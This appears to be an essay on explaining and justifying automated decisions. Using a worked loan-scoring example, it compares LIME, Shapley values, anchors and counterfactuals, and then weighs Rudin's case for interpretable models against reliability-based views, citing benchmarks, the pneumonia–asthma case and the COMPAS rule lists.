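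Practical versions use simpler inputs than these. For text, the program deletes words, and for images it greys out patches. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (2018) explains that for tables of numbers, the user has to choose how to divide each column into intervals.

The best evidence for LIME in the original paper comes from a model that sorted internet postings by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of the test data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy figure did not reveal this flaw because the test data had the same pattern. An overseer who saw the explanation would know not to trust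 the model on other texts.

With a curved model, the result depends on which variants count as close. Suppose an opaque model gives the applicant 46 points but has learned that, in her line of work, an income of 60,000 euros usually comes from unstable self-employment. LIME weights a variant at distance D by exp(−D²/σ²), where the user chooses the width σ. The table shows four variants that differ only in income.

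| Income (thousand euros) | Model's score | Weight if σ = 5 | Weight if σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 38 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 42 | 47 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Fitted effect of 1,000 euros more | | +0.5 | −0.13 |

With the narrow width, the line shows more income helping her, and with the wide one it shows more income hurting her. Wachter and colleagues used a similar curve to make this criticism of LIME. They compare it to asking a stranger which way is north, where the most useful answer depends on how far you plan to drive. Each line is partly right, because a small pay rise would help this applicant and a very large one would not. LIME also draws its variants at random, so two runs can differ even at the same width. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) lists this randomness among the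 sources of uncertainty in LIME's results.

### Shapley values

The applicant may also want to know why she scored worse than other people. Shapley values assign each of her features a share of the gap between her score and the average score. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to machine learning under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

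Suppose the bank's applicants have, on average, an income of 45, a debt ratio of 15 and a postcode rate of 3. The average score is then 40 + 22.5 − 6 − 3 = 53.5, and the applicant's score of 46 is 7.5 points lower.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 40 | 45 | 0.5 × (−5) = −2.5 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 20 | 15 | −0.4 × 5 = −2 |
| Default rate in postcode (%) | 6 | 3 | −1 × 3 = −3 |
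| Total | | | −7.5 |

The calculation is this simple only because each feature in the bank's formula works independently of the others. Suppose the bank also deducted 6 points from anyone with both a below-average income and an above-average debt ratio. Starting from an average applicant and changing the income first, the extra deduction appears only when the debt ratio changes. In the opposite order, it appears with the income. The Shapley value averages over all possible orders, so each feature bears 3 of the 6 points. For a model with n features, the general formula is

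φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only this division has three desirable properties: the contributions sum to the actual prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share doesn't fall when the model changes to depend on it more. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) notes that LIME doesn't guarantee an exact division of the gap.

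Three features have eight possible subsets, but thirty have more than a billion, so programs usually approximate the values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the original general-purpose approximation treats features as independent. Income and debt ratio are not independent, because debt ratio is calculated from income.

The proof also doesn't determine whom to compare the applicant with. The bank could compare her with people from her own area, who have an average income of 35, a debt ratio of 20 and a postcode rate of 6. Their average score is 43.5, so she scores 2.5 points higher, entirely because of her income. Her postcode now contributes nothing to the difference, although the bank still deducts six points for it.

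### Anchors

Anchors, an extension of LIME, looks for a short rule that was enough to settle the decision. The program starts with one fact about the case, generates variants that share this fact, and counts how often the decision stays the same. It adds more facts until this proportion, called the precision, reaches a chosen level such as 95 per cent. Among the rules that reach this level, it selects the one that applies to the most cases.

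Suppose that 400 of 1,000 variants have an income of at most 40,000 euros, and that the bank's formula refuses 300 of them. That is a precision of 75 per cent, which is too low. Suppose also that 100 of these 400 have a postcode rate of at least 6 per cent, and that the formula refuses 96 of those. The program can now report that an income of at most 40,000 euros and a postcode rate of at least 6 per cent lead to refusal 96 per cent of the time.

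A loan officer can learn from this rule that most such applicants fail whatever their debts. The rule could mislead the applicant with the paid-off loan, because it leaves out her debt ratio, the one item in her file that is wrong. She meets both conditions, but her true debt ratio of 5 gives her 52 points, so she belongs with the four who pass.

### One refusal with many true explanations

The four methods give different results because they help with different questions.

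| Method | Question | Result for the applicant with 46 points |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the decision? | An income of 48, a debt ratio of 10 or a postcode rate of 2 |
| LIME | How does the score respond to changes near this case? | +0.5, −0.4 and −1 point per unit |
| Shapley values | What accounts for the gap from the average score? | −2.5, −2 and −3 points |
| Anchors | Which facts were nearly always enough? | Income at most 40 and postcode rate at least 6 |

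In one calculation the nearest change is to the applicant's income, while in another her postcode makes the largest contribution. These results are consistent, and no further fact about the model would establish either one as the real reason. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note that a single method can also produce several explanations, as the three loan counterfactuals show. Combinations of changes add many more. For example, an income of 44 with a debt ratio of 15 also gives exactly 50 points.

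Wachter and colleagues regard this variety as useful and recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since the closest one may concern something they can't change. They also assume a reasonable limit on the number, because enough of them could reveal trade secrets or let people game the model. The institution that made the decision will then usually choose which explanations to leave out.

### Explanation hacking

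*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines how an institution can exploit this choice. It compares the practice to p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many statistical analyses and publishes the one with the desired result. The published calculation may be correct, but readers draw the wrong conclusion because they don't know about the others. A lender can similarly choose the true explanation that suits its interests. The paper contrasts an explanation that mentions retirement savings with one that mentions debt. A bank that sells retirement accounts would have a motive to prefer the one that mentions savings.

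The bank in the running example could advise every refused applicant to earn more or borrow less, and never mention postcodes. Each applicant would receive a true statement about her own case, but none would learn about the feature most likely to provoke a complaint. Commercial motives might also influence which explanation applicants receive. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes a platform that would combine explanations with targeted advertising, arguing that explanations for consumers have remained rare because there has been no way to make money from them. An advertiser of evening courses would presumably pay more to appear alongside refusals that mention income.

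Advice on how to qualify next time is particularly open to this kind of selection. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) explains that methods for generating it often exclude age, ethnicity and other features that a person can't change. This makes the advice more practical, but someone who suspects discrimination needs to know about those features. The paper concludes that such advice doesn't suit a person who wants to contest or audit a decision, who needs an explanation that is as faithful to the model as possible.

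Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think explanations should aim at understanding, and that institutions should give the core reasons for a decision before any advice. The bank would have to mention the postcode even though the applicant can't change it. It would still have some choice over which reasons are core, since how the reasons rank depends on the method and the comparison group.

They also consider having institutions register their explanation method in advance, as some scientists register their analyses. A bank that had committed to Shapley values and a particular comparison group couldn't switch after seeing an awkward result. It could still pick a convenient method at the outset, so registration would protect applicants best if a regulator or another outsider approved the choice. Another proposal is to call advice a recommendation, so that nobody mistakes it for the reason behind the refusal.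 That is honest and easy to do, but an applicant who receives only a recommendation still doesn't know the reason.

### What explanations should contain

Technical standards can't settle the choice of explanation either. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) lists five properties that computer scientists look for in an explanation: it should be simple, match the model's outputs, predict well on new cases, give similar accounts of similar cases, and match the model equally closely for different social groups. Researchers can measure all five, though whether existing methods match the model is disputed. But the three loan counterfactuals are equally short and all exactly true of the bank's formula, so these tests give the bank no reason to choose the one about the postcode.

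Article 86 of the European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act sets some minimum content for explanations. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and significantly affect a person. Anyone who considers such a decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights may request a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

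Shapley values or a set of counterfactuals could help a bank describe the main elements of its decision. None of the four methods can describe the system's role in the procedure, because they examine only the model. If a loan officer saw the 46 points but refused the applicant for a reason of his own, these methods would not reveal it. The Act separately requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret the output correctly. The newsgroup example suggests that LIME is better suited to helping them than to helping applicants.

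Like Hildebrandt, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. To justify a refusal, the bank has to show that it obtained the data lawfully and that the law allows it to decide on this basis. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise argue that explanations of a model's output can't by themselves show that a decision should be overturned.

A court may require more than explanations of individual decisions. The Dutch government used a system called Systeem Risico Indicatie to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. In 2020 the district court in The Hague found it unlawful because the state had not provided enough verifiable information about how the system worked and how it analysed risk. Telling each suspect which change in their records would have lowered their score would not have supplied that information.

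## The view that high-stakes models should be readable from the start

An applicant with a copy of the bank's loan formula can check any reason the bank gives her, so the formula needs none of these explanation methods. Some computer scientists think institutions should make serious decisions only with models like this, whose workings are themselves the explanation. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

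### Rudin's argument

Rudin is mainly concerned with explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the opaque one. If the simpler model always gave the same output, a bank could use it in place of the original. If the bank still needs the original, the two models must differ in some cases.

A person who reviews decisions with the help of the imitation is therefore working from an account that is sometimes wrong. If the imitation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it misdescribes the other 10 per cent, and the reviewer can't tell which those are. It can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has used, so an imitation could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race, and a defendant who saw it would wrongly believe that the model had used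 his race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and inferred that COMPAS itself depended on race. (The false alarm rates that ProPublica counted don't rely on that formula.)

The next premise is that opaque models are often unnecessary. Rudin makes this claim mostly about tabular data whose columns mean something to people, such as income or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team improved performance much more by using the results to find and correct faults in the data. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model.

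If a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one, using the opaque one adds a risk of misleading people and has little benefit. Rudin concludes that institutions shouldn't use opaque models where the stakes are high.

The point about imitation doesn't apply to every post-hoc explanation. The three counterfactuals for the loan applicant are exactly true, but none of them could replace the formula, because each describes only one case. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change by the computer's measure may not be the easiest for the applicant, and because a counterfactual doesn't help an official combine the score with facts outside the database. COMPAS, for example, leaves out how serious the current charge is. Judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they have to.

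Long questionnaires also make errors likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, and if staff enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, about 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain at least one error. A defendant who can't see how the answers produce the score will struggle to show that an error mattered.

### Scoring systems, rule lists and additive models

A scoring system gives a few whole-number points for each fact and adds them up. Doctors have written hundreds by hand. Rudin describes a scoring system that the learning algorithm RiskSLIM produced to predict arrest within three years of release from prison. It gives up to two points for the number of earlier arrests, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and it subtracts one for being 40 or older.

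| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2. If he can show that one of the arrests was someone else's, his score drops to 1 and his estimated risk falls from 73.1 to 50 per cent.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits the case decides it. To keep the list short, an algorithm can look for the one that minimises

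(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. There are far too many possible lists to try them all. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CORELS algorithm, which calculates the best score that any extension of a partial list could achieve. If the algorithm has already found a complete list that scores better, it discards the partial list and all its extensions. When no lists remain to check, it has proved that no list built from the candidate rules scores better on the training data than the best one it has found.

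A generalised additive model has more freedom. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The bank's formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. With a curve for income, the model could add points up to 50,000 euros and subtract them above that, and anyone could see the change on a chart. Newer versions add terms for selected pairs of features, so a high income could count against self-employed applicants only. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used version, builds its curves from many small decision trees.

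### Three rules that matched COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on ProPublica's data from Broward County to predict rearrest within two years. It produced this list.

| Order | If the defendant is | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a man aged 18 to 20 | arrest |
| 2 | aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences | arrest |
| 3 | someone with more than three prior offences | arrest |
| | none of these | no arrest |

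The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. The learned rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS, with the cut-off ProPublica used, was right 66.0 per cent of the time. Each figure varied by almost two percentage points from one part to another, so the difference between them is too small to show that either is more accurate. Random forests, support vector machines and several other methods did about equally well.

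The result is damaging to COMPAS because courts pay for it and defendants can't inspect it. It is weaker evidence about complicated models in general than the tests of random forests and the other learned models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would be readable if the company published it. All the methods were wrong about a third of the time, and the short list reproduced the racial gap in false alarms. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because black defendants in the data were on average younger and had longer records (4.4 crimes compared with 2.6).

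### Why a simple model is often available

Many different models can fit the same records almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If the best model misclassifies 10 per cent of borrowers and the margin is one percentage point, every model that misclassifies at most 11 per cent belongs to the set. Models in the set may make different predictions about the same applicant, which could support an appeal.

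*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that a large Rashomon set probably includes a model with whatever other properties people want, such as having few features or relying on ones they trust. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains the reasoning geometrically, treating each model as a point, with models that predict alike close together. The explanation assumes that every complicated model has a simple model within a distance δ, much as a chain of short straight lines can follow a smooth curve. If the Rashomon set is big enough to contain a ball of radius δ, that ball contains a simple model, which must be good because every model in the ball is. If the set has room for four separate balls, it contains at least four such models.

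Measuring the set directly is hard, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb. If several quite different algorithms perform alike, as they do on the rearrest data, the set is probably large. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces the effect to noise in the world. Whether someone will be arrested or lose a job depends partly on unrecorded events, so the data can't single out one model as best. By the same reasoning, simple models should do worse where the features nearly determine the answer.

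The argument is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. The good models may not fill a ball, and "simple" here can mean a polynomial of lower degree, which a loan officer may not be able to read. Still, institutions sometimes give up on readable models too early. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well on the data, and an additive model from her team won one of the prizes.

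### Pneumonia and asthma

A well-known example of what readability can reveal comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s. It tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that on one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that weights the features and adds them up. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

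Another team on the project was testing a method that learns readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was real in the records because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

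The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they could not tell what else the network had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home too. They used logistic regression instead and accepted the loss of accuracy.

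Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with one of the original datasets, which recorded 46 features for each of 14,199 patients. About 11 per cent of the patients had died. This time a readable model was the most accurate of those they compared.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.858 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.849 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 |
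| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The additive model learned the asthma pattern again, and its charts showed that a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk. Nobody had noticed these two effects in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, the risk looks lower because these patients may get earlier and more intensive care.

A reviewer who sees the asthma chart can delete the term. The method centres every term on zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the model's predictions overall. The reviewer can also redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, or treat the odd result as a reason to inspect the records. The heart rate chart, for example, had no patients between 40 and 120 beats per minute because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

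The reviewer still can't learn from any of this how much asthma should raise the risk, because the records include few asthmatics who went without intensive care. Retraining the model without the asthma feature might not help either, because a related feature such as wheezing could take over its effect. The reviewer also needs to know enough medicine to find the chart strange, and to know how the hospital will use the prediction. Caruana (2022) pointed out that the uncorrected model works well for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they actually receive.

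### How much accuracy readable models give up

Rudin's premise about accuracy has become harder to defend as a general rule. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) still supported it in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, which compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. Since then, a new kind of opaque model, the tabular foundation model, has moved ahead in accuracy. Developers train a large neural network in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. A bank can then give it past loan records and a new application and get a prediction without training its own model.

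Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, publicly rank methods on 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with a default random forest set at 1,000. A method rated 400 points above another is expected to beat it on about 91 per cent of datasets. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the full ranking as it stood this autumn.

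| Method | Readable | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | no | 1,957 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned | no | 1,411 |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | yes | 1,254 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), default | no | 1,209 |
| Explainable boosting machine, default | yes | 1,192 |
| Linear model, tuned | yes | 988 |

With default settings, the readable model is almost level with XGBoost, one of the most popular opaque methods. But when the models are tuned, the ratings predict that it will lose to LightGBM on about 71 per cent of datasets and to the leading foundation model on about 98 per cent. The ratings count wins regardless of margin, so they don't show how much accuracy a particular institution would lose by choosing the readable model.

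The accuracy lost by using a readable model varies a great deal. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine, which is readable, scored 0.8430. The foundation model TabICL scored 0.8440 but took almost 20 minutes to process test cases that the readable model handled in a tenth of a second. *XNNTab* (2025) reports much larger gaps. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932 on the same data, so most of the gap came from using logistic regression, not from requiring a readable model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions. A team therefore has to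 try several methods, and those that search for very compact models take longer to train.

Lenders have some reason to expect readable models to be less accurate. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a foundation model predicted default better than CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, on 13 of 14 datasets. Rudin's conclusion now needs an extra premise about how much accuracy readability is worth. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s thought readability was worth a good deal, because they feared errors that their test data could not reveal.

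### Photographs, trade secrets and thousands of curves

Images, sound and text don't come in columns that each have a meaning. A single pixel doesn't reveal a bird's species, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin argues that models for such data can be readable in other ways. She describes a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. Such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they were adapted from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but not how it judged them to be similar.

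Additive models can be hard to read as well. Caruana and colleagues also built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. A doctor can look at the few terms that matter most for one patient, but nobody could work through the whole model in their head, as Lipton's test requires. John (2025) adds in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that the curves are not always unique. If two features rise and fall together, moving points from one curve to the other can leave the predictions unchanged, so a chart may overstate what the data show about either feature.

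Firms object to readable models on commercial grounds, because nobody will pay for each use of a three-line rule that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. She also proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. Her weaker alternative is a duty to report how well readable methods perform on the same task, which has become more useful now that the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models differs so much between datasets. Another worry is that applicants will game a published formula. Rudin answers that a well-designed credit score should improve only when someone becomes a better risk. The bank's formula fails that standard, since an applicant could gain points by moving to another postcode.

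### Readable but unjustified

A rule can be clear and still be a bad reason for a decision. Rudin mentions a 1928 parole score by the sociologist Ernest Burgess that counted being a "recent immigrant" against a prisoner. The first rule in the CORELS list similarly uses only age and sex to predict that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested, which leaves him nothing to rebut even though he can fully understand the decision.

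Angelino and colleagues accept that their rule lists may be unfair, but say that people can debate fairness more easily when they can see the model. Their results support this. When they left sex out, CORELS found another list that predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. This list is about as accurate as the first, but it predicts no arrest for the 19-year-old. His lawyer could compare the two lists and ask what the court gains by counting his sex against him.

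## The view that tested reliability is enough

Anyone can read the two CORELS rule lists, yet each is wrong about roughly one defendant in three. Some philosophers think this error rate matters more than whether people can read the rules. They argue that an overseer deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how often it is right about similar cases, but does not need to know how it works.

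### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019, using medicine as his example. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, although its mechanism remains uncertain. Experience had shown that both drugs helped, so doctors prescribed them and patients benefited.

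Theories about why a treatment ought to work have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group. London concludes that where causal knowledge is this patchy, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" without concrete evidence that their other benefits make up for any loss of accuracy.

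London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues studied. He thinks the low risk predicted for asthmatics was correct under the usual care, but that it would have been a mistake to use the prediction to decide who needed that care, a task nobody had tested it for. London would approve each model only for stated tasks, much as regulators approve a drug for stated conditions. He adds that a readable model can encourage misuse, because people may mistake a sensible-looking pattern for a cause. But Caruana's team found the problem with asthmatics by reading a rule, and a trial might have revealed it only after a hospital had sent some of them home.

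The comparison with drugs supports a stricter test than accuracy on old records. In a randomised trial, some patients get the drug and others don't, so the trial measures the drug's effect. A model's accuracy on old records shows only that its predictions match what happened. A model could predict deaths very well and save nobody, if doctors would have treated the same patients anyway. London therefore wants trials that compare the use of a model with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients.

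### Other ways to get what explanations are for

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that the demand for interpretable models treats one possible solution as if it were the problem. People usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as assurance that a decision is justified or that a model doesn't discriminate, and they may be able to achieve that purpose more directly without it. For instance, a bank could compare its refusals and defaults across social groups, or submit pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Krishnan also doubts that "interpretable" is precise enough to serve as a requirement. Like Hildebrandt, she separates explaining an output from justifying it. In a passage that Pedeferri (2021) quotes, she compares describing a neural network's calculations to explaining your answer by describing how your neurons are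 firing. She doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, starts from the purposes of explanations, which are to help people check decisions for fairness, pursue their own goals and notice wider social harm. Taylor argues that this often requires information about reasons, which is difficult or impossible to extract from opaque systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. In 2020, for example, many British students received calculated grades instead of taking final exams. The calculation took account of how schools were expected to perform, so students at weaker schools got lower grades. Anyone with the results could look for such a pattern by comparing schools, without an explanation of any single grade.

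Karlan and Kugelberg add that supporters of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy, and they see no good reason for the difference. In *Algorithmic Explainability*, Babic and Cohen (2023) would rather face the trade-offs directly than rely on explainable AI, which they call "fool's gold".

These substitutes work best for aims that concern many people at once. A comparison of refusal rates may show that a bank treats women worse than men, but the applicant with the paid-off loan won't learn from it that her file is out of date.

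### Whether people explain themselves any better

People who object to opaque models often want a person to decide instead. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) reply that people are opaque too, and that critics hold software to a standard no human decider meets. They quote a researcher's remark that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-groomed young applicant than an unshaven one. A checker swayed by appearance will probably give another reason, and may sincerely believe it. Zerilli and colleagues also mention a review finding that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. A judge can state how much weight each factor received in sentencing, but can't report the mental process that produced those weights.

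Psychologists have shown how easily people give false accounts of their own choices. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other one and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Yet in three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found evidence that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

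Zerilli and colleagues still support some form of right to explanation. They want everyday explanations of what counted and what would have changed the result. They object to rules that require insight into a model's inner workings, such as a House of Lords committee's proposal in 2018 to delay some systems until they could provide a "full and satisfactory explanation". They think the degree of scrutiny should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. For parole or medical screening, they would combine advance certification with regular independent reviews of performance.

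Critics answer that a person can respond to questions, has to stand by a stated reason and risks a penalty for a bad one. Suppose a loan officer says he refused one applicant because of a short work history, then approves another with a shorter one. His manager can ask him to explain the difference, so he has a motive to apply the reason he gave, even if it played no part in his first decision. The experiments offer some support for this. When participants later chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In a similar study of political opinions by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, the change in opinion was still present a week later, especially among people who had given reasons. A post-hoc explanation usually has no such influence on an opaque model's later decisions.

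Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist to counteract bad motives, which machines don't have. But penalties also discourage carelessness, and the companies that build and use the machines do have motives. A better reply is that someone other than the decider can answer for the decision. A regulator can question the bank's managers and fine the bank. The bank can also commit itself to its explanations, as it would under Wachter and colleagues' proposal that lenders promise to approve anyone who meets the stated condition. The difference between people and models is therefore a reason to hold institutions responsible for their software, but it doesn't show that the software has to be readable.

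Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* defends a higher standard for machines on other grounds. It argues that human minds developed slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are much alike and people know roughly which mistakes to expect. Opaque models differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly, so they could discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for. If Hill is right, long experience with human decision-makers reveals little about a new model, and each model needs its own evidence. Whether that evidence must include the model's inner workings depends on how much tests can show.

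### Why accuracy is only part of reliability

In the theory of knowledge, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, applies this idea to software and calls the result computational reliabilism. He counts a system as reliable if it tends to give correct outputs across an appropriate range of cases. To judge this, he considers technical checks, such as validation against real data, and also whether the model draws on established knowledge of its subject and whether its results survive debate among scientists.

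Durán uses a face classifier to explain why he asks for more than accuracy. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. It reached an AUC of 0.954, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that it hadn't simply memorised the photographs. Durán still thinks the system's output doesn't justify anyone in believing that a particular person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on law and social conditions, and the network used only faces. Researchers can also raise accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

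Debate plays a clearer role in another of his examples. A system called BenevolentAI searched biomedical data and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that it might weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm some patients. The researchers who had proposed the drug largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported their original belief in it. The critics could raise their objections from knowledge of how the drug acts in the body, without tracing the software's calculations.

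Durán's version is more plausible than one that relies on accuracy alone, but it still requires somebody to understand the subject well enough to judge whether the model's inputs could bear on the answer. That person may be the scientist who approves the system rather than the officer who uses it, so the officer can rely on the result without following how the model reached it. Durán also accepts that he has no general method for weighing the different kinds of evidence when they conflict, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a system is reliable enough to use.

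### How much a test can show

For the part of reliability that tests measure, statisticians can calculate how much a given number of cases shows. Suppose a bank's model is right about 900 of the 1,000 borrowers in its test data. If p is the observed accuracy and n the number of independent cases, the approximate 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.019, so the interval runs from 88.1 to 91.9 per cent. If the bank repeated the test many times with new borrowers, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true accuracy.

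When a model makes no errors in a test, this formula gives a margin of zero, which is too optimistic. A better method is to find the highest true error rate, e, that would still produce a perfect result at least 5 per cent of the time. The probability of no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when e is about 3/n, so 3/n is the usual upper bound at 95 per cent confidence.

| Independent test cases | Margin at 90% accuracy | Upper bound on the error rate after no errors |
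|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | 0.03% |

None of this requires seeing inside the model, but the test cases have to be independent. If a hospital tests a model on ten scans from each of 100 patients, and the model is either right about all of a patient's scans or wrong about all of them, the hospital has only 100 independent cases. The margin of error is then 5.9 points, instead of the 1.9 points that 1,000 independent cases would give.

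### When new cases differ from the test

The argument depends on Huang and Grote's condition that the cases a system handles in use resemble those in the test. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity in medical models a problem partly because it may make it harder to ensure that the models work in new settings. Claims about the reliability of targeting software depend on the same condition.

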